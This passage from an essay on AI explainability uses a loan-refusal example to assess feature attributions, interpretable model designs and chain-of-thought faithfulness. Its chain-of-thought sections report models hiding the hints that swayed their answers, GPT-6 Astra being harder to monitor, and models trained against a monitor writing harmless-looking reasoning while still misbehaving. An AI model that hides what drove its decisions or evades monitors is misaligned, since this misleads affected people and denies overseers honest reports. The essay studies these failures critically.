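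A worst-case theorem may prove little about the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested specific cases. They first took a simple family of curves, ax^n − x with a drawn at random, and showed that for suitable baselines the sign of the attribution is wrong about the direction of the slope in between a quarter and a half of cases. They then trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of them image collections. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on almost every task. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did on the images. These experiments date from 2022 and used small networks, so they don't show how often attributions mislead people about a current language model. The theorem doesn't depend on the year, though, and anyone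 who claims that a particular model is an exception has to justify that claim.

A Shapley value near zero can come from large effects that cancel out in the average, which casts doubt on some published conclusions. One group of medical researchers used Shapley values to study which patients a cancer trial should exclude, and took a value near zero to mean that an exclusion rule had no effect on the survival result. To find out whether the rule mattered, they would have to remove it and recalculate the result.

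In the loan example, a Shapley value correctly gives the share of the gap between this applicant and the baseline that we should assign to her income. But she wanted to know what would have changed the decision, and the theorem shows that, in general, she can't learn that from the value.

### Do the scores depend on the model?

A more basic requirement is that an attribution should change when the model changes. Some methods popular in the 2010s did not meet it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network. They replaced the parameters of a network that recognised objects in photographs with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so an explanation of what it had learned should have changed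 completely.

Randomisation did not change the maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, or those from Guided GradCAM, which builds on it. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In its maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after several rounds of randomisation, although the pattern of positive and negative signs broke down almost immediately. The outline remained partly because the method multiplies the gradients by the input itself.

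In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong answers. They compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random, where an explanation that stays the same afterwards cannot have been about the connection between scan and diagnosis. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit in a network that had learned nothing general about digits. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. People had found the maps convincing because the outlines were in sensible places, so the maps were plausible but not faithful.

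Later work found that some methods do not have this fault. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, gives different results when the parameters are randomized. Researchers still use the test, and they now use random networks as controls for other kinds of explanation too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to an image classifier designed to show how much each patch of a picture contributes. The classifier's maps changed a great deal when the parameters did, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test cannot establish that, because an attribution can change with the parameters and still fail to show which rule the model uses. Replacing the "both" rule with a random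 one would usually change its Shapley values, but they would still not distinguish "both" from "either".

### When methods disagree

An attribution can also depend on the method used to compute it. Let x₁ stand for low income and x₂ for short employment, and suppose the model computes x₁² × x₂. For facts coded 0 or 1, this is exactly the "both" rule, since squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. SHAP gives ½ and ½, as before. Integrated gradients gives ⅔ to low income and ⅓ to short employment, because its path runs through fractional values, which no applicant can have and which squaring does change. The plain gradient at (1,1) is 2 for low income and 1 for short employment. All three calculations are correct, but they measure different properties of the same formula, and only someone who knows the definitions can tell which property is relevant.

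Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how practitioners deal with conflicting explanations in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement between two explanations and used the answers to define several measures, such as whether two methods pick the same most important features, rank them in the same order, and give them the same sign. They then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets and eight models, and found frequent disagreement. They also showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. Many relied on rules of thumb, such as preferring a method they already knew.

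This matters to an applicant because the lender usually chooses the method. A lender with several attributions could send her the one that ranks her postcode lowest, and every number in the letter would still be correct. It could choose the baseline in the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues found that integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with one that set each feature to its minimum, and that there was no way to know in advance which baseline suited a task.

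The practitioner study is now four years old, and critics in 2026 were still calling feature attributions unstable, though often on old evidence. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, cites a 2018 experiment to argue that nearly identical inputs can receive very different explanations even when the prediction stays the same. Leonelli also argues that an applicant who challenges a SHAP or LIME explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model, since the explanation has no formal relationship to the model itself. This is too strong for SHAP, because Shapley values have an exact relationship to the model's outputs, although many different models can produce the same values.

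### From scores to sentences

Few applicants want a list of numerical scores, so developers increasingly have a language model turn the scores into prose. The prose may be much easier to accept, because people expect an explanation to be selective and to name causes. Cedro and Martens (2026) argue in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* that a list leaves readers to work out the story themselves. They want explanations to be narratives with a beginning, a middle and an end, in which connecting words make the relations between the facts explicit.

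They illustrate this with a credit application, where positive SHAP scores point towards bad credit risk. The requested amount of €3,632 has a score of +0.13, the applicant's age of 22 has −0.12, renting has −0.04, and the purpose of the loan (a car) and the applicant's sex (female) have −0.03 each. Their plain description lists these facts and their scores in order of importance. Their narrative begins with the amount, which "on its own" pushes towards bad risk. Her age then counteracts this. "Building on that shift", renting reduces the initial concern, the remaining facts help a little, and "as a result" the model classifies her as a good risk.

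The scores support some of this narrative. The amount has the only positive score, age has the largest negative one, and the negative scores outweigh the positive one by 0.09. But the narrative also describes the model starting with the amount and then moving on to her age, and the scores contain no such sequence. A Shapley value is an average over all orders, so it favours none of them. "On its own" is unsupported for a related reason. Under the "both" rule, low income does nothing on its own, yet its score is ½. "Building on that shift" implies that the effect of renting depended on what came before, but the scores don't show how the facts combine. "Concern" suggests an attitude that nobody has found in the model. Even the conclusion requires knowing the baseline. The five scores show that this applicant comes out 0.09 better than the baseline, but if the baseline is bad enough, she is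 still a bad risk.

Words like "because" and "despite" raise the same difficulty. If a lender writes "We refused you because your income is low", most people will think that a higher income would have got them the loan. This is true under the "both" rule and false under the "either" rule, but the score is ½ under each. Now suppose an applicant's long record of punctual payments has a score of −0.1, and the lender writes that it refused her despite this record. She will assume that the record helped her. The negative score shows only that it lowered the probability of refusal on average, across sets of facts that mostly leave out some of hers. Combined with everything else in her application, the record may have made no difference or even counted against her.

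A better prompt would not fix this, because the language model that writes the letter has only the scores to work from. The gap may even widen as the writing improves. One of the seven measures that Cedro and Martens propose is how much less predictable an explanation becomes for a language model when its sentences are shuffled. Shuffling affects a story much more than a list, so the measure favours text in which the order matters. This makes it useful for telling stories from lists, as they intended. But Shapley values have no order, so a writer can only do well on the measure by adding one. Cedro and Martens mention separate work that checks whether a text reports the rank, sign and size of each score correctly. A letter could pass that check and still mislead the applicant about what to change.

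The lender can get the missing information by running the model again with a higher income and everything else unchanged. If the model then approves the application, the lender can justifiably use the word "because" in its letter. Experimenters can also compare letters based on attributions with the reasons the model itself writes, to see which describe its behaviour better.

### Building a readable model instead

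Cynthia Rudin rejected the whole approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that an explanation that agreed with the model on every input would amount to the model itself, so we could use it instead. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some inputs, and the person affected cannot tell whether their case is one of them. Rudin also denied that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of a table of meaningful facts. Her best-known example is a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses only age, sex and the number of previous offences, and it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts were using.

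Rudin's advice removes the problem in the two-fact example. An applicant who can read "refuse if income is low and employment is short" knows that changing either fact would avoid the refusal, so she doesn't need an attribution. A lender whose data already consist of incomes, debts and payment records probably has no good reason to ignore this advice.

Our lender, however, gives a page of text to a language model. Leonelli thinks Rudin's advice relied on a choice that no longer exists in many fields, because no decision tree can do what a large language model does. That is true of the model's full range of abilities, but the lender may not need all of them. Leonelli proposes using a language model only to turn the application into proposed values for a fixed list of variables, such as employment status and income. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities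 for how each depends on others, then calculates the result. Experts would specify the network in advance, so an applicant could challenge a particular link in it. This is a design rather than a working system, and Leonelli says translating text into variables is its most uncertain part. If the language model recorded someone on parental leave as unemployed, the decision would be wrong even if every later step could be inspected.

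In *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing*, Madsen (2024) argues that explanations added after a model is trained are often unfaithful, and that models meant to be readable are either not readable or too limited for general use. Faithfulness is also hard to test. One can delete a word and see whether the answer changes, but a model that has never seen text with gaps may react to the gap itself. Madsen therefore hid random words during training so that the model would be used to missing words. The same attribution methods were consistently faithful on models trained this way, whereas before their faithfulness had varied with the model and the task.

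### A language model with named concepts

In August 2026 the company Guide Labs published *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters that was designed to be readable from the start. Steerling learns by filling in hidden words, and it generates text in blocks instead of strictly one token at a time. As in Madsen's thesis, hiding words gives the model a learned state for "no information here", which can serve as the baseline for an attribution.

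The main change comes just before the output. Before it turns its last vector into word scores, Steerling rebuilds that vector as a sum:

rebuilt vector = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has a fixed direction, and the model computes how strongly to apply it at each position. Because the final step is linear, the score of a word such as "refuse" divides exactly into one contribution per concept plus the remainder. Anyone who changes a concept's strength at that point can calculate in advance how the score will change. This avoids the ambiguity of the three rules because the concepts' contributions simply add up.

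To create the named concepts, Guide Labs had a language model attach short tags to 44 million passages from 6.6 million documents, which produced about 14 million different tags. A program sorted these into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. A language model named the rest, and the company merged near-duplicates, leaving 33,732 labels. A smaller model then applied these labels to the 1.5 trillion tokens of training data. Guide Labs trained Steerling to predict hidden words and detect the labelled concepts at the same time. Further terms in the training objective pushed the unnamed concepts to cover what the named ones missed, without duplicating them.

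People mainly checked the machine's work. In a study of 100 concepts, annotators saw only each concept's most typical words and judged whether they formed a recognisable idea. They said yes in 55% of responses and found 17% incoherent or noisy. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, they rated the machine's names 3.98 out of 5 for fit on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. So the machine's names seem to be about as good as human ones, but quite a few of the concepts are unclear.

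The usual objection to such designs is that they weaken the model. Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, across a thousandfold range of computing power, and reports that the layer shifts performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models scale. The layer takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million and about 4% in Steerling, and is projected to take up less than 1% in the largest models. Steerling, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, has an average benchmark score within roughly 10% of that of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is encouraging, but all these figures are the developer's own, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the concept layer from that of less training.

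On average, 87.6% of the size of a score comes through the concept layer rather than the remainder, slightly below the 91.5% the company expected based on its smaller models. This headline measure of readability should also be read with care because it includes the unnamed concepts, which far outnumber the named ones and have no descriptions. An applicant could therefore learn that concepts account for most of her refusal without learning what they are.

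Steerling also explains only its last step. The layers that decide how strongly each concept applies are an ordinary transformer, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make those layers understandable. Suppose "financial hardship" made the largest contribution to "refuse". The model may have needed both her low income and her short employment to apply that concept, or either one may have been enough. To trace an answer back to the words of the application, Steerling uses integrated gradients, with the learned "no information" state as the baseline. This is a more sensible baseline than a row of zeros, but it still doesn't show whether the model needed both facts or only one.

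A concept's name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender. Its reported contribution to the score would still be correct, and changing its strength would still have the predicted effect. If the lender's model had a concept labelled "employment history" that also contained the applicant's sex, the explanation would give her the correct number but omit the use of her sex, which she would have most reason to contest.

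## Is a model's own explanation an account of how it reached its answer?

A lender whose model has refused an application can ask the model why. The reply, called a self-explanation, is usually much easier to accept than a list of Shapley values. What the applicant can learn from it about the refusal depends first on whether the model wrote it before or after deciding.

### Before the decision and after it

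The lender's original prompt ends with "Decision:" and the model immediately produces "refuse". If somebody then asks for reasons, nothing in the reply can have caused the refusal. The reply may still draw on whatever did cause it, because the attention blocks can reach the vector from which the network computed "refuse". But the model doesn't need that information to write a convincing letter. Its input contains the application and the word "refuse", and anyone who had read a few refusal letters could write one from the same material. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people often explain their own behaviour in this way.

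A chain of thought comes before the answer. A user can get one by adding "think step by step" to the prompt, and developers train reasoning models to write long ones unprompted. Since the model processes this text before answering, a sentence about the applicant's debts can raise the probability of "refuse". But the text may have no effect, if the model would have refused whatever it had written. It may contribute to the refusal but omit a factor that contributed more. Or the model may settle on an answer from the application alone, then write the text to fit.

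One can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues did this with Anthropic's Claude models by cutting chains of thought short, adding mistakes to them and paraphrasing them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found the answer's dependence on the text varied a lot from task to task. As the title of *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* suggests, a model may score badly on this measure just because it is good at the task. If it can solve a problem without reasoning, it will give the same answer when its reasoning is deleted.

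### Cues that the explanation leaves out

Suppose a branch employee types "I'd turn this one down" at the top of the applicant's file. The model rejects the application, and its chain of thought discusses only the applicant's debts. If the lender deletes the note, runs the model again and gets an approval, then the note changed the decision and the explanation omitted it.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this kind of comparison in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave the model a few worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position for a new question, and that their explanations never mentioned the pattern. When the favoured option was wrong,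 the models wrote detailed arguments for it, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. As a forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains, if a model could reach its answer only through the written reasoning, a cue that leaves no trace in that reasoning should not affect the answer.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested explanations that a user requests separately from the answer. In their main example, Llama 2 rejected a résumé for a senior software job. They asked it to change the résumé by at most five words so that the answer would become yes, and it replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. They then submitted the edited résumé in a new session, where the earlier conversation could not influence the result. The model answered yes, so they counted the explanation as faithful. They also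 asked models to list or black out the words needed to classify a text. These explanations passed if the model answered "unknown" when shown the text without those words.

"Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?" tested five models on four tasks and found no kind of explanation that was faithful across all of them. The largest Llama 2 gave faithful counterfactuals only for film reviews, and faithful lists of important words only for two of the other tasks. For film reviews, counterfactuals worked best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and text with the important words blacked out for the larger Falcon model.

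Passing this test shows that the model correctly stated what would have changed its answer. It does not show that the model stated what caused the answer or that it consulted its own workings. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model could pass by imitating people well enough both when it judges résumés and when it edits them. Parcalabescu and Frank objected more generally that such tests compare outputs with each other without measuring how the model works inside. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) repeats this objection.

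### What reasoning models leave out

The models in these early experiments had no special training in reasoning. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that did in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put six kinds of hint into exam questions, such as a professor's opinion or a file that appeared to contain the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When the researchers trained models in a setting that rewarded following hints, the models learned to follow them but mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

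Young repeated the main experiment in early 2026 with 12 models whose parameters are public, several of them only months old. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer for each question. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought depended on the hint or merely mentioned it. By this standard, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used had almost no relationship to its score.

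DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its result in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. So neither percentage is a fixed property of DeepSeek-R1, and the newer figures are not evidence of progress since 2025.

The share of hints counted as acknowledged depends heavily on how acknowledgment is defined. Young also used a second procedure, which counted any chain of thought containing a phrase such as "the professor said" as an acknowledgment and sent only the rest to a panel of three other models. The table gives the share under each method, leaving out the sixth hint, which only reordered the options.

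| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrases first, then panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

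Almost every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but the judge found that only about half relied on his opinion. In many of the others, the model presumably noted his opinion and then argued for the same answer on other grounds. In the loan case, a check that only looks for the word "colleague" would pass an explanation that says a colleague recommends refusal, then discusses the debts at length and concludes that they are decisive.

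The applicant would probably never see the chain of thought. Young searched the reasoning and the final reply separately for words that signal an acknowledgement, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the replies. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and zero. The experiment doesn't establish Young's inference that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, because the prompt asked them only to select one answer, and a short reply has little room to explain the choice. Still, a lender that sends out the reply and keeps the reasoning on file should expect the two to differ.

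All these experiments use planted cues, which may be unlike anything in ordinary use. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without such cues. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it might say yes when asked whether applicant A is a worse risk than B, and yes again when asked whether B is a worse risk than A. Either argument could look sensible to someone who saw only that one. Arcuschin and colleagues found that reasoning models did this sort of thing less often than other models, but still did it sometimes.

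### Is chain of thought an explanation at all?

Barez and colleagues conclude from such evidence that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They wrote the paper because many researchers assume otherwise. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medicine.

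Most of the argument concerns sufficiency. A transformer computes many things in parallel, while a text can only present one line of reasoning at a time, so the text will probably leave out some of what contributed to the answer. The model may also have several routes to the same answer. If someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, the model still answers 12. A chain of thought can also contain an error that the model corrects without saying so. It may work out a triangle's longest side as 16, then use the right value of 13 in the next line, so a reader who followed the written steps would get a different result. Researchers who traced a model's circuits found that its stated and actual methods can differ even in simple addition. To test necessity, researchers can change activations directly and observe what happens to the answer, which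 requires no text from the model.

Barez and colleagues distinguish causal from faithful chains of thought. A chain of thought is causal if changing it would change the answer. To be faithful, it must also include every relevant step. A causal chain of thought may therefore leave out relevant steps, even though what it contains contributed in some way to the answer.

Their full definition of faithfulness is harder to accept because it also requires the reasoning to be sound. If the lender's model refused people for being Capricorns and wrote exactly that, the explanation would be unfaithful by this definition because the reasoning is absurd, even though it is what the applicant would want to know. The definition would therefore exclude the most useful explanations of bad decisions.

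Barez and colleagues also say that a statement is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. The program with two checks is a counterexample, since the postcode caused the refusal but changing it would not have reversed the decision.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that omitting a hint makes a chain of thought incomplete, which is different from unfaithful, since all explanations omit things. They first confirmed the usual result on three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters: the chain of thought didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint changed the answer. In one of their other tests on the same texts, they adjusted the model's parameters until it had unlearned a single step of the reasoning, then checked whether its answer changed. For the smallest model, at least half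 the texts they could examine contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

They also sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. They take the rise from one attempt to 16 as a sign that models left out the hint mainly for lack of space. But if a model ever mentions the hint, more attempts will raise the chance of at least one mention. A model that mentioned the hint 13% of the time would do so at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time, but an applicant gets only one explanation.

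Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer. Then:

direct effect = p(question with hint, original reasoning) − p(question without hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(question without hint, hinted reasoning) − p(question without hint, original reasoning)

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers took the reasoning that the model had written after seeing the hint, placed it after the question without the hint, and measured the new probability. They used only reasoning that never mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and task, so the reasoning carried part of the hint's influence to the answer.

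This does answer the charge that the model merely adds its reasons afterwards, but I doubt it would console the applicant. The employee's note would lead the model to write at length about her debts, and that reasoning would then lead it to refuse her. The letter would describe a real cause, and it would pass any test that changes the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. But it would leave out the note, which she would most want to challenge.

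### Text that the model needs

A better defence of chains of thought is that models need them for hard tasks. A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is A" in a single forward pass, without writing anything about it. But if a task is too hard for one pass, the model has to put intermediate results into the text, where later tokens can use them and a reader can find them.

METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It replaced multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing, with mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. It kept only the problems that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, so a correct answer after a clue meant that the model had used it. METR then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a programmer's note that gave the answer as the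 length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To find out whether a clue required reasoning, METR asked the model to solve it without a chain of thought and measured the probability of the right solution. The three clues it copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial for every model.

METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without reasoning. It found only three in which the chain of thought plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. Another model, OpenAI's o3, read the problems, chains of thought and answers without seeing the clues, and judged whether the solver had used one. It identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly judged that no clue was used in 96.2% of those without. It did almost as well with trivial clues, which the chains of thought often didn't mention.

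These results are impressive for catching a model cheating, but they need some qualification as evidence that the text explains the answer. METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to follow the clues at all. It also deliberately used a loose standard. Given the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a text would pass if it said the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 came from a dream, and then added 7. That text has the right arithmetic but misstates where the numbers came from. When METR instead checked whether the text mentioned the clue, the models were unreliable even on difficult clues.

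If a loan decision requires the model to add up debts from six accounts and compare the total with income after tax, its chain of thought will probably contain the sums. But our lender's model gave "refuse" a probability of 0.93 without writing any reasoning. It didn't need written reasoning to reach that answer, and a chain of thought on the same application might not mention what led to it, whether that was debts, postcode or a colleague's note. The lender can repeat METR's check by running each application with and without a chain of thought. If the decision and its probability are the same both times, the argument from difficulty gives no grounds for trusting the chain of thought.

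Newer models may also need less text for a given task, or have more control over what they put in it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) says that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone who reads its chain of thought is less able to detect behaviour of concern. According to OpenAI, Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI saw no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It still concluded that developers need ways to audit a model other than reading its reasoning.

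Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends the activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before the next token. The safety experts in the article worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. If that happened, METR's argument would apply to fewer tasks.

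### Can a model report its own states?

A model's explanation of its own answer would deserve more trust if the model had some access to what happens inside it. To test for this access, researchers need to know something about what is inside the model, and one way is to insert a concept themselves. They record the activations when the model is about to talk about a certain word, then subtract the average for many other words to get a vector that represents the concept. They add this vector to the activations while the model is processing something else and ask the model whether it notices anything.

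Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes tell when a concept vector has been injected into their activations and name the concept. When Lindsey injected the vector for "all caps", Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought immediately. The timing matters because a model that had first written a line in capitals could have worked out the answer by reading its own text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a version of the experiment that guards against models being right by luck. The prompt tells the model that half the trials are controls with no injection, so a model that always says yes will be wrong half the time.

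The reports are less reliable in their details. Opus 4.1 also called the injected thought "overly intense", which Lindsey warns may be an embellishment prompted by the question's wording. One sentence can therefore contain both a name that depends on the model's internal state and a confabulated description. The experiments also concern a single injected concept, and sometimes detecting one does not show that a model can say which of forty facts led to a refusal.

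In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked more generally which internal contents a model can report. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the vector there affects the final vector at the same and later positions, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

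J = average of ∂(final vector) / ∂(vector at this layer)

The Jacobian lens, a method named by Gurnee and colleagues, multiplies an activation vector by J, and then by the matrix that turns final vectors into word scores. The result is a ranking of the words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many texts is meant to pick out what the model could put into words in general, rather than what it is about to say in one text. Unlike a verbalizer, the method needs no second model.

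Researchers first told the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high just before the answer, and when they replaced its direction with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". To see whether only these directions matter for reports, they split the vector for each concept into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Swapping this part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the larger remainder did so in 5%.

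The reportable part also affects answers that the model works out without writing intermediate steps. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and "spider" ranks high in the middle layers although the word appears nowhere in the text. Replacing the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changes the answer to 6. Across 50 prompts of this type, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time. So for some questions, a model could in principle report a concept that actually helped produce its answer.

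But a model can have a concept available to report without using it for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. "Spanish" had ranked high in every case, but the continuation didn't depend on it. If the model said it had written in Spanish because it recognised the language, it would be naming a concept that was present in its activations but misstating the cause.

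Asking a question can also change what there is to report. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right places, but no number appeared in the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and determined the answer. So if the lender asks whether the postcode affected the decision, the question may make the postcode reportable, whatever happened in the forward pass that produced "refuse". The lens only covers concepts that fit into a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues think it captures the reportable contents only approximately.

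Developers could try to train models to give better reports. Turpin and colleagues tried to teach models to say when they are exploiting a flaw in their reward, but Zaman and Srivastava find it unclear how far this behavior generalizes, because the test cases closely resembled the training cases. Rewarding reasoning for how it looks is also risky. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor's judgement of the chain of thought became part of the reward, and models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving.

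Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, but did not train it on how to act when uninterrupted. Its uninterrupted behaviour improved anyway. Words such as "honest" now appeared in the lens in those situations, and removing the directions for those words undid most of the improvement. The training seems to produce, without any sense of commitment, a modest version of the effect that Peters described in people who give reasons. A lender that trained its model to say it disregards postcodes might find that the model then disregards them more often. To check, the lender would still have to change the postcode on some applications and compare the decisions.

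## What does a traced circuit explain, and who supplies its meaning?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the computation inside the model and found that it had reached 95 in a different way.

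The researchers traced a circuit. A network doesn't come divided into the parts that make up a circuit, so they first had to choose how to divide it.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron, which is one of the numbers that come out of the fixed curve in a feed-forward block, often responds to several unrelated things. This makes neurons hard to use as the units of a circuit, though they are the obvious choice. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), from Anthropic's online series *Transformer Circuits Thread*, used very small networks to study how this happens.

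Suppose a network has only two numbers to record three concepts: debt, income and address. It can give the concepts directions 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0) for debt, (−0.5, 0.87) for income and (−0.5, −0.87) for address. To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each of the two numbers by the matching number in that concept's direction and adds the results. If only debt is present, the check for debt gives 1 and the other two give −0.5. A function that turns negative numbers into zero then removes the −0.5s. This works well if the concepts seldom occur together, but if all three are present, they cancel out and both numbers are zero. Someone who looks only at the first number cannot tell income from address, because it is −0.5 for both.

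Not all researchers accept superposition as the reason why neurons are hard to read, but the methods for splitting up activations are based on it. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that converts a vector of activations x into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list. Its training minimises

(difference between x and rebuilt x)² + penalty for the numbers that are not zero

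Each number in the list measures one internal feature, a direction in the activations that seems to represent one concept. In 2023, Anthropic used this method to extract many readable features from a one-layer transformer.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how the model computes the next ones from them. The step from one layer to the next is very hard to follow because a feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. To address this, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders in 2024. A transcoder predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input, so it can replace the block. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has only a few features active at a time.

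### Linking the question to the answer

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the addition result. They trained transcoders in which each internal feature reads the vector at one layer and contributes to the output of the feed-forward blocks at that layer and every later layer. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million internal features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

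These stand-ins are not very accurate. In a smaller 18-layer model, replacing all the feed-forward blocks with them left the most likely next token unchanged in about half of the test cases. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the stand-ins for each text they study. They add the missing part of each block's output back in as an "error" and copy the attention weights from the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the model on that text, but it may reach that output by different steps.

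An attribution graph shows how the parts of this corrected version affect each other. Its nodes are the tokens of the text, the active internal features, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of the link from internal feature s to internal feature t is

link(s → t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

and the links into t add up to its total input. The feature attributions that a lender might send an applicant go directly from her income to the decision, whereas this graph has intermediate steps.

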